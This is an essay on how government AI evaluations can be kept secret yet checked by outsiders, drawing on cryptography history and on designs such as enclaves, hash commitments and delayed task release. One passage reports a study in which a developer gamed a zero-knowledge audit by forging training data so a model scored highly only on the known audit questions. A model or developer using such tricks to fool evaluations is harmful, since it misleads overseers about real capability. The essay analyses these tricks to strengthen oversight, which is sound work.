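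In 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it made Rijndael the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA had reviewed the finalists and advised NIST, and in 2003 it approved AES for Top Secret information if users chose one of the longer keys. This approval was unusually informative because the agency was relying on the cipher to protect its own government's secrets. The best general attack published since then, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key.

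After the Dual_EC affair, NIST asked outside experts to review its procedures. They reported in 2014 that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted principles for developing cryptographic standards, including openness and technical merit, and promised to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It still consults the agency, as the law requires.

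NIST also held an open competition for post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, survived almost five years of public scrutiny before two researchers broke it in 2022 with an attack that ran in about an hour on an ordinary processor. Public scrutiny took years to expose the flaw, but did so before NIST made SIKE a standard.

### What carries over to AI testing

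Secret cryptography research was cumulative for the people with access to it. GCHQ's mathematicians extended Ellis's idea, IBM's designers used their knowledge of a secret attack to build a better cipher, and the NSA corrected its own hash function. Outsiders had to rediscover most of this.

Outsiders also couldn't tell the NSA's good advice from its bad advice when they received it. The agency did not explain its correction of SHA-0 or its choice of points for Dual_EC. Outsiders would have adopted Dual_EC if they always trusted the NSA, and kept SHA-0 if they always distrusted it. They could eventually tell the difference because NIST had published both algorithms in full.

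Anyone can attack a published cipher, and others can usually verify a successful attack for themselves, for example by checking that two files have the same fingerprint. Outsiders can't attack the NSA's AI benchmark this way because its tasks, harness and scoring rule are all secret. In that respect it resembles Skipjack before 1998, when the public had only a short report from people who had seen the design.

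Outsiders can test a released AI model, though, much as Blaze tested a device without knowing its cipher. If the NSA judged that a model fell below its threshold, and a university team then showed the model taking over a well-defended network, people would have good reason to doubt the benchmark or the threshold, but they would not know which was wrong. The team would also have to wait for the release, and if the model was closed, the team would be testing it with safeguards in place, while the NSA may have tested it without them.

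Outsiders would also have less time to find flaws in an AI evaluation. DES was a standard for more than 20 years, so a discovery in 1990 still mattered to its users. If outsiders took even three years to discover that an AI benchmark understated hacking ability, developers would probably have replaced every model that the agency had wrongly passed. But there were few academic cryptographers in the 1970s, whereas AI has a large public research community and companies that may know more about their models than any agency does, so the government's lead could be shorter or nonexistent.

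### The statement of 2 December 2026

AI companies were ahead in the latest case. Their private disclosures of weaknesses in current cryptography led to the US agencies' joint statement of 2 December 2026, which did not name the affected systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' conclusion that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Read literally, this allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. On the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

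Experts tried to work out the rest from the NSA's technical guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, but accepted RSA and a larger curve as temporary measures. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA, so he would have expected the same choices even without a new attack. If he is right, those choices are very weak evidence for Valsorda's conclusion.

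Rumours did not settle the question. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that a source Schneier considered reliable had told him P-256 was "broken", but Schneier warned that cryptographers use this word differently from other people. An attack that reduced the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would count as a break, yet nobody could carry it out. According to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. Outsiders could not tell whether either company knew about the discovery or was being cautious like everyone else.

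That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical papers on a different AI-made result. They concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Anthropic had first shown the papers to a group of outside cryptographers, who stated publicly that there was no short-term danger. The new method was faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and other experts could check that claim in the papers. A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned another discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal.

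NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this assessment does not seem to cover the private disclosures. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

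The agencies had a good reason to withhold the method. Organisations need years to replace their encryption, and a published attack could help criminals in the meantime. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of someone stealing such discoveries from the AI companies, and the thieves would then know more than most of the people defending against them. The agencies could have named the affected systems while withholding the attack, though even that might tell a skilled mathematician where to look. They could also have set a date for publishing the details, so that cryptographers could later check whether "no immediate and widespread threat" had been a fair description.

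Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. The designers of DES waited 20 years to explain what they had known.

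## What does each arrangement reward in evaluation researchers?

The designers of DES also waited 20 years for public credit for discovering differential cryptanalysis, and by then others were known for it. James Ellis of GCHQ died in November 1997, a few weeks before the agency disclosed his work on public-key encryption.

Researchers may do careful work for its own sake, but they also need jobs, so fewer will repeat an old test or search it for mistakes if doing so brings no credit. The table compares the credit typically available in three settings. Its entries for classified work are partly inferred from the rules.

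| | Academic and independent evaluation | Standards body | Classified programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the work | Conference reviewers, other researchers and funders | Colleagues, public commenters and laboratories that use the method | Supervisors, cleared colleagues and the agency that wants the result |
| What counts as output | Papers, benchmarks and software | Guidance, test results and reference data | Findings that officials can act on |
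| How fast it must come | By the next conference deadline or model release | Often over several years | Before an official has to decide, sometimes within 30 days |
| What the next employer can see | Papers and code under the researcher's name | Public documents, some without named authors | A job title, references and any unclassified work |

### Credit for new benchmarks

Authorship brings academics a reputation, credit for discoveries and a better chance of a job, as the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Against Authorship* points out. This system rewards creating a new benchmark, because other researchers cite the benchmark's paper whenever they use the test. A researcher who reruns an old benchmark and gets the same result has less to report.

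*Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, shows what leading conferences accept. The team started with 46,114 articles from six conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, of which only 14 dated from 2018 and 2019. A language model then removed clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522 for 29 experts to examine. The experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

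About 78% of these articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are easy to obtain. For example, questions from a maths exam without calculators will mostly involve easy arithmetic, so they may not predict how a model handles larger numbers. The review puts the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling at 27% in one passage but seems to imply 39% in another.

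Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators claimed. About a third compared the results with a human baseline, and a similar share compared the benchmark with others on the same subject. Only 16% compared models statistically.

All 445 articles had passed peer review, so a researcher could evidently publish at a leading conference without evidence of validity or a margin of error. The preference for new benchmarks over replication is a plausible inference, but this review can't test it because it excluded articles that only reran or lightly repackaged existing benchmarks.

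The experts' own judgements were only moderately consistent. Two reviewers read each article in a random sample of 46, and their mean agreement, on a scale that corrects for chance, was 0.524. The measure is

κ = (*p* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

where *p* is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree and *k* is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means that they agreed about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look, although a figure as low as 16% would be hard to explain by disagreement alone. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and these may be better or worse.

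Open researchers can still earn credit by criticising old tests. The creators of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that three governments used in their joint exercise, did not analyse the models' errors. Others later did, and another group wrote similar new questions and found that models scored significantly lower on them, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. Desai and colleagues published a paper comparing existing benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the conferences it criticises. Researchers seem to earn more credit for a replication that finds something wrong, so they have less reason to publish one that confirms the original.

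The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but developers can limit those firms' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A firm that needs early access to a developer's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer over the current one. No study seems to have measured whether this changes what the firms report.

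### A standards body with ten million dollars

People at a standards body get credit when other laboratories adopt their methods. Adoption can take years, but this system rewards work that academics may find dull, such as certifying a batch of steel or recording why a set of photographs changed. The results are public, so a statistician who leaves NIST can show a future employer the report on a new method. Individuals don't always get the credit, though; CAISI's reports on Chinese models, for example, appear under the centre's name.

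CAISI has had trouble competing for the people it needs. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted to attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A bill then before the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

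Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan from a government technology fund raised CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. It puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the $10 million CAISI had without the loan. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

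A small team that has to keep up with new models has little time to recheck old results, while a larger one can more easily assign someone to repeat them. Nobody has published how CAISI staff divide their time, so this is a guess about the effect of the budget, but money very likely makes some difference.

British evaluators also receive more visible credit. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported others privately, so this is weak evidence about which institute is better at finding them. But someone from UK AISI can point to those documents in a job interview. *Measuring what Matters* also lists UK AISI among its author affiliations, so working for a government tester need not keep someone from publishing academic research.

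CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

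Burns's removal could discourage other developers' employees from taking temporary government jobs, since their old employer might count against them. CAISI has depended on such people from the beginning. The new leaders it announced in 2024 included Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, and academics from Stanford and the University of Southern California, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Christiano was still the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026, so the leadership turnover has not driven out all the technical staff, though the Associated Press reports departures.

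Since the halt to its public assessments, CAISI has offered evaluators less of what draws them to a standards body. They can still do the work, but other laboratories can't adopt or criticise most of it. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. The move would also give political officials more say in whose work counts as good.

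### What nuclear weapons scientists worked for

A weapons designer can create something that shapes world politics and still have no publication to show for it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent two and a half years at the Livermore weapons laboratory. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book *Nuclear Rites*, describes how he began as a peace activist. His 2003 chapter "The Death of the Authors of Death" is about prestige and creativity among weapons scientists. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists it in a book on credit and intellectual property.

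Secrecy shaped how the scientists saw themselves. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, Gusterson says clearances and secrecy made them a privileged but somewhat isolated elite with strong group loyalty. They also lived with a vague sense of surveillance, which some internalised. The laboratory applied its secrecy rules unevenly, and individual scientists interpreted them differently.

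The scientists also had nuclear tests, a demanding way to judge each other's work. In *Designed for death*, Gusterson told Caldicott that life at the laboratory revolved around designing and testing weapons until the tests stopped. The designers "really lived for" improving old designs, for example by getting more explosive yield from less material. A design that failed in a test would have been hard to pass off as a success, even among friends.

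That source of credit disappeared when testing ended. In a later essay, Gusterson (2005) follows three generations of weapons designers. The first two fit the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which a burst of creativity leads to a period of filling in gaps. Weapons design then matured and withered, whereas Kuhn would expect puzzles to accumulate until another generation rethought the field.

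Much of a nuclear weapon designer's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested in 1995 that if testing ended permanently, nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, gradually disappear. Younger designers would inherit the files but lack the judgement of people who had taken a weapon through to a test.

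Secret work can still help someone get a job within the classified system. Thomas Ramos, a Livermore physicist, had written a classified history of the laboratory's X-ray laser programme in the 1980s. When he later wanted a new position, he took that history to an associate director's office and went on to write a history of the whole weapons programme, as he recalls in the American Institute of Physics' *Thomas Ramos*. He could use the document because the person he showed it to also had a clearance.

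The laboratories have changed what they reward while remaining just as secret. In 2011 Gusterson argued that scientists' peer-reviewed publications fell sharply after a private consortium began running Los Alamos and Livermore, and that publications no longer counted when the government assessed the managers. Managers also discouraged scientists from raising concerns that could affect their bonuses. Livermore lost many jobs in the same period, which would reduce publications anyway, but secrecy can't explain the fall because it hadn't changed.

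### What carries over to AI evaluators

A reputation based on trust among colleagues takes time to build, and a two-year tour may be too short. An evaluator who waits six months for a clearance loses a quarter of the tour before seeing the secret tasks, and may spend the last few months looking for their next job.

Teams also lose tacit knowledge more easily when people leave quickly. Suppose ten people build Weir, the invented water-utility test, and leave at random but at a steady rate. After three years, about seven will remain if the average stay is ten years (10 × e^(−3/10) ≈ 7.4), but only about two if the average stay is two years (10 × e^(−3/2) ≈ 2.2). Those two may be the only ones who know that a strange score usually means the fourth machine needs restarting.

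Weapons designers, however, had very few other places to use their main skill, while AI evaluators can work for developers, universities or independent firms. A developer can test an applicant's programming in an interview and ask a former supervisor for a reference, so secrecy may do very little harm to an engineer who wants to join a company. It probably hurts an aspiring professor who has to explain two years without papers much more.

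High private pay has mixed effects on evaluators' independence. An evaluator who could easily find a better-paid job has less to lose by annoying a government supervisor, but may be less willing to annoy a developer that might hire them next year. Public reports would let later readers look for signs of such leniency, but would also give evaluators more opportunities to please a future employer.

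AI evaluators may find it harder than weapons designers did to tell whether their work is good, because they rarely see whether a score predicts what criminals would do with the model. Without that feedback, colleagues may judge an evaluator by how sophisticated the test looks or how useful officials find the report.

### The attractions and costs of secret work

Evaluators doing classified work can see their results used. One person's transcript analysis could affect whether a model becomes a covered frontier model, and therefore who gets early access to it. But CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it in 2026, and Transformer judges that the results had little effect on the decision, which followed a struggle among senior officials. A classified evaluation could be ignored in the same way, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

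Secret programmes can also offer unreleased models and intelligence about real attackers. A researcher who wants to study how a criminal group might use AI may find no better place. CAISI also gets early access to models, so researchers don't need a classified job for that. The appeal of secret programmes also depends on computing power. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that American spy agencies had too few advanced chips on their classified networks to fully install or test the latest AI systems. The White House had approved a secret emergency request for $9 billion to fix this.

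Evaluators who don't have to publish are free from academic fashion. They could run the same test on every new model for five years, fixing its mistakes and keeping its scale intact, without having to show that each year's work was novel. Livermore's scientists had some of this freedom, since MIT Technology Review describes them as spared the bureaucracy of academic life and motivated by invention. But evaluators benefit from this freedom only if their agency values long series of measurements. If it rewards only urgent answers about the newest model, their work will follow the agency's changing priorities instead of academic fashion.

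The clearest burden on researchers is prepublication review. People who have had access to secrets usually have to let the government check related writing before they publish it, often even after they leave their jobs. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, submitted an article for review that criticised the theories behind the nuclear arms race. After the laboratory's security authorities had reviewed it, two members of a security team claimed that the article contained classified information. The laboratory later dismissed him. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), a news organisation, reported that someone connected with the House Armed Services Committee had asked to see his publications.

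Doyle's article was a political argument, and a paper on statistics would probably attract less attention from Congress. One case also isn't enough to tell how often reviewers change their minds. But an evaluator who hears about it may decide that even an approved article isn't worth the risk. The NSA's classified cyber journal avoids part of this problem by giving authors credit among cleared readers, but university hiring committees still can't read their papers.

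Pressure to please a single customer is harder to document. The Pentagon halved the size of its operational testing office, which assesses whether weapons and other systems work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, sees this as a signal in favour of faster adoption and against rigorous testing. An analyst in the smaller office might reasonably conclude that finding more problems would not help their career, but we can still only infer whether the cut has made the remaining testers more lenient.

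Scientists who do both classified and open work can bring the customer's interests into open research. Vogel's dissertation on American germ warfare research at Fort Detrick examines leading civilian microbiologists who also advised the military. They gave the programme outside expertise, but they also helped to discipline dissent among their civilian colleagues. AI evaluation could develop a similar elite if the few academics with clearances also decided which open research was published or funded.

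An agency can make secret work limit evaluators' careers less by separating it from work they can take public credit for. UK AISI's Inspect software is public, so its programmers can show their code to anyone, whatever they tested with it. Statisticians can similarly point to NIST's report on statistical models. A classified laboratory could let each evaluator spend part of a tour improving a method on public models, then apply that method to its secret tasks. To encourage corrections, it would have to promote people for finding mistakes in its own benchmark, including mistakes that make an earlier decision look wrong.

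## How can outsiders check an evaluation without seeing its secrets?

A laboratory will miss some mistakes in its own benchmark even if it promotes people for finding them, and cleared reviewers will miss some too. Most of the experts who might find the rest have no clearance. Several designs would let these experts check part of an evaluation without seeing the sensitive material. Some of these designs are in use, and others are pilots or proposals.

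### Reporting the method without the questions

The simplest design is a checklist of facts that evaluators should publish about each test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, how it was built and graded, how evaluators ran the model, the model's scores, comparison scores such as those of human experts, and the conclusions.

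Many of the criteria cover facts that would hardly help an attacker, such as the number of questions and runs or how often graders agreed. For sensitive material, evaluators can publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. In a sample by McCaslin and colleagues, readers can see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol and is of average difficulty, but not which pathogen it concerns. Alternatively, evaluators can show the withheld detail to an independent body, such as UK AISI, and publish that body's statement about it.

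The checklist also covers which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators decided this before the test. In another sample, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score means only that more testing is needed.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of its 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so others probably did worse.

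The omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

A complete report helps other teams rebuild a test and later readers understand what the evaluators did. But McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can follow the checklist fully and still report a badly flawed test. The owners of Weir, the invented water-utility test, could report every setting accurately without knowing that one misconfigured machine blocked every attack.

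### Running a secret test on a secret model

Developers don't want to hand over their models to evaluators, who in turn want to keep their questions private. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that kept both secret. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, using private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

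The tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure has four main steps:

1. One party rents the enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software in the enclave, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each party checks that the hash matches software it trusts.
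3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Code runs only if both approve it. Either can hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends summary scores to the evaluator, and the parties close it down.

Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. The parties still have to trust that the software has no exploitable flaw and that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from one of the two companies they had to trust not to collude. Using a third company's cloud would have made the demonstration stronger.

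The technology has advanced since 2024, when a trial with UK AISI and Anthropic tested the obsolete model GPT-2 on five rows of data. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software for both. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with CAISI on testing with confidential data, models or benchmarks, including those kept confidential for national security. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces the research but gives no results.

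UK AISI could use an enclave to run its private tasks on an unreleased American model without showing the developer the tasks. Two agencies could also use one to compare their secret scores, learning only whether the scores differed by more than ten points. But repeating the comparison often enough would gradually reveal the scores, just as repeated verdicts reveal a secret threshold.

Enclaves are less useful for finding mistakes. The international network's institutes found the misnamed file in their hacking test by reading transcripts, which an evaluator who receives only summary scores can't do. The developer could agree to release transcripts, but these might expose how its model works. A hacking test would also need a simulated network inside the enclave, which is harder to check for leaks than a list of questions. And the law would still require an agency to get approval before putting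 classified tasks on a commercial cloud, even if they were encrypted.

### Fixing the test in advance

Outsiders may also suspect that an evaluator changed the test or the threshold after seeing the scores. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that someone commits to a message by publishing or sending a value and can later "open" the commitment by revealing the message.

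Weir's laboratory could put its tasks, scoring rule and 30% threshold in a file, add a long random number, and publish a hash of the result. Nobody could work out the contents from the hash, and the laboratory could not feasibly produce a different file that matched it. If it released the file and the random number five years later, anyone could recompute the hash to check that the file had not changed. The random number is essential because without it, outsiders could guess simple contents. If the laboratory hashed only a whole-percentage threshold, for example, an outsider could try all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

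CAISI could have used a commitment to prove that it had chosen its nine benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agencies behind the December statement on cryptography could have published a commitment to their full assessment and revealed the assessment after organisations had replaced the affected systems. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*, a blog post, reports that Anthropic used hashes this way for software flaws that its Mythos model had found. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing them would have been dangerous.

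An evaluator can sometimes show that it used the benchmark it committed to without opening the commitment to the public. In *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, the benchmark's owner lets an auditor inspect it and later gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the evaluation used the same version without revealing anything else. If the evaluation runs inside an enclave, the software can check the hash instead. A developer could then know that its model was tested on the version of Weir that a cleared reviewer had approved.

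A commitment does not show that a test is good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes verified scores on an unknown benchmark as "information-free in a vacuum", and suggests that evaluators also prove facts about the data. A dishonest laboratory could commit to ten thresholds and reveal only the convenient one, so each commitment should have a public label and a set date for revealing it. A laboratory that corrects a task should publish a new hash and keep the old file.

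The developer should also commit to its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a hidden model's accuracy. It found that a developer who knew the audit questions in advance could forge training data so that its model scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. The proofs were valid, but they covered only the audit questions. Six of the nine published schemes it examined were at least partly vulnerable. The paper recommends test data that is independent of the model and its training data. To achieve this, a developer could commit to its finished model before the evaluator draws new questions.

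*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes putting such commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. A single government agency could probably do as well by printing a hash in the Federal Register.

### Public versions of classified reports

An agency can write a classified report with all the details and a public version without the sensitive ones. The Pentagon has long used a version of this practice. In 1983, Congress created a Pentagon office, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to test weapons before the military buys them in bulk. The office reports to Congress every year. Under the U.S. Code, a Director who submits a classified or controlled report must submit another version at the same time. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes the requirement that this version be "unclassified" and free of distribution controls.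 A separate section of the code requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online, with exceptions for classified, proprietary and certain other information.

The public reports were often specific. Breaking Defense said they sometimes gave experts and reporters their best view of a weapon's technical problems, such as an F-35 gun that couldn't shoot straight. Readers could learn that a weapon had failed and later ask whether anyone had fixed it.

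Public access then narrowed. For 2021 the office planned a public report and a fuller one containing controlled unclassified information. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The staff fell from 126 to 30. DOT&E still produced its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that March, but on 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of reports from its website. Readers now officially need a military access card to see them.

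The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to compile scattered details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined, and AI makes combining them easier. But foreign governments had years to download the old reports, so removing them now protects little. The case for withholding future reports would be stronger.

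POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law. Military Times reported that two members of Congress asked the department to explain the removal by 26 August. On 17 August, anyone who knew the exact address could still open the files on the Pentagon's website, and POGO had collected them and posted its own links. Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the September 2001 attacks, but that time they gave printed copies to news organisations.

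The office's practice lapsed even though it had a legal duty to publish, had done so for 25 years and had readers in Congress. CAISI's public assessments had none of these protections when the White House halted them. An agency that published summaries of classified AI tests should therefore deposit copies with libraries it doesn't control. It could also print a hash of the classified report in each summary, so a cleared historian could later confirm that nobody had changed the report. Readers still couldn't tell whether a summary left out something important, but a cleared auditor could compare it with the full report and publish an opinion.

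### Releasing retired tasks

Outsiders can check the most about an evaluation if they eventually get its tasks. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing audit data once a developer has learned much of it, so an evaluator has to replace its tasks anyway. The evaluator could publish the old tasks after a fixed delay, as NIST does with the relevance judgments from its search-engine competitions.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 secret tasks, ten of them faulty, and each year it retires 20 at random and releases them two years later. The first batch has about a 90% chance of containing at least one faulty task. If outsiders recognised the fault, they could ask the laboratory to check its other tasks for the same fault and correct old scores. The 80 tasks kept each year would link the new scores to the old ones.

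Random selection matters because a laboratory could otherwise release only its best tasks. The laboratory could publish a separate hash of each task before testing, then use the numbers from a public lottery to decide which tasks to retire and release. Outsiders could check the released tasks against the hashes to confirm that they were the ones the laboratory had used.

The two-year delay is a compromise, because a shorter one would speed up corrections but give developers a more current guide to the remaining tasks. After two years, developers may have withdrawn the models, so the corrections would come too late for the original decisions, but they could still improve the next test. Some material could never be released on a fixed schedule, including nuclear weapons information, unfixed software flaws, and tasks that would expose an intelligence source. An official would have to review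 each batch and could use these exceptions to withhold far more than necessary.

### Scoring secret forecasts

Outsiders can learn something about the quality of secret work without seeing most of it. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) measured how often Canadian intelligence analysts were right. It used internal reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. These reports gave the forecasts as probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10, but the finished reports left those numbers out.

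The reports contained 3,881 judgments. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had a numerical probability. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%. After excluding unclear outcomes and a few other cases, Mandel and Barnes were left with 1,514 forecasts.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074, which breaks down as

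0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The 0.240 is the variance of the outcomes. The 0.182 measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, so they explained 0.182/0.240, or 76%, of the variance. The 0.016 is a penalty for probabilities that did not match how often events occurred, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. When Mandel and Barnes used a formula to make the forecasts more extreme, the average mismatch fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They warned other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

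The exclusions could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, since vague forecasts are hard to mark wrong. Mandel and Barnes therefore put the unclear outcomes back with partial marks, which raised the Brier score to 0.090. Treating forecasts with words like "could" as 50% raised it to 0.097, but both scores are still good.

Outsiders can follow the statistics because the paper comes with a dataset of the 1,514 forecasts. They can't fully check how the experts judged outcomes, because the researchers removed sensitive details from the quoted examples. A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and translated words such as "likely" into numbers. The 2,013 forecasts they could code showed the same accuracy and underconfidence, so the work was cumulative at least for people with access.

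An agency testing AI could attach a probability to each of its conclusions and later publish its Brier score, which measures how accurate those probabilities were. The agency would need many forecasts of outcomes that its own decisions didn't change. Real attacks are too few, and the agency's decisions can change them, so it could instead forecast how far a model will get in a supervised attack on a real network, or how well it will do on tasks that another institute is still writing.

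### Building a companion test

A companion test is an unclassified test designed to rank models in the same order as a classified one. For Weir, a team could invent a factory with fictional control software and give models a similar chain of obstacles. Anyone could run this test, check it for faults and use it to compare models. To show how closely the two tests agree, the agency would run both on the same models and publish the correlation between their scores.

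Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across 12 models. To find its uncertainty, statisticians convert a correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Here *z* is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.33, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.82 to 2.13. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97.

The formula assumes 12 independent models, but several may come from one developer or share training data. If the 12 provide only as much information as six independent models, the interval widens to 0.33–0.99.

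Even if the true correlation between the companion test and the classified test is 0.9, predictions for a single model can be far off. If scores on the classified test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, predictions from the companion test will typically be off by 20 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 9 points. The 95% margin is at least 17 points, so a model with a predicted score of 25% could well be above a 30% threshold. The companion test would help outsiders rank models whose scores are far apart, but it could not replace the classified test near the threshold.

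The correlation could also be high even if the two tests measure different things. Generally stronger models tend to do better on most tests, and a shared scoring format can also make tests agree, as Desai and colleagues found. The agency should therefore check that the companion test predicts the classified scores better than an unrelated test does, such as one in mathematics.

A small change in format can make a public test a poor guide to its secret counterpart. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. On a harder format, where they had to identify every correct answer, Reed and colleagues report 35% for o1 and 44% for o3, though the sets of questions also differed slightly. If the easier version had been the public companion to the harder one, outsiders would have seen no improvement from o1 to o3.

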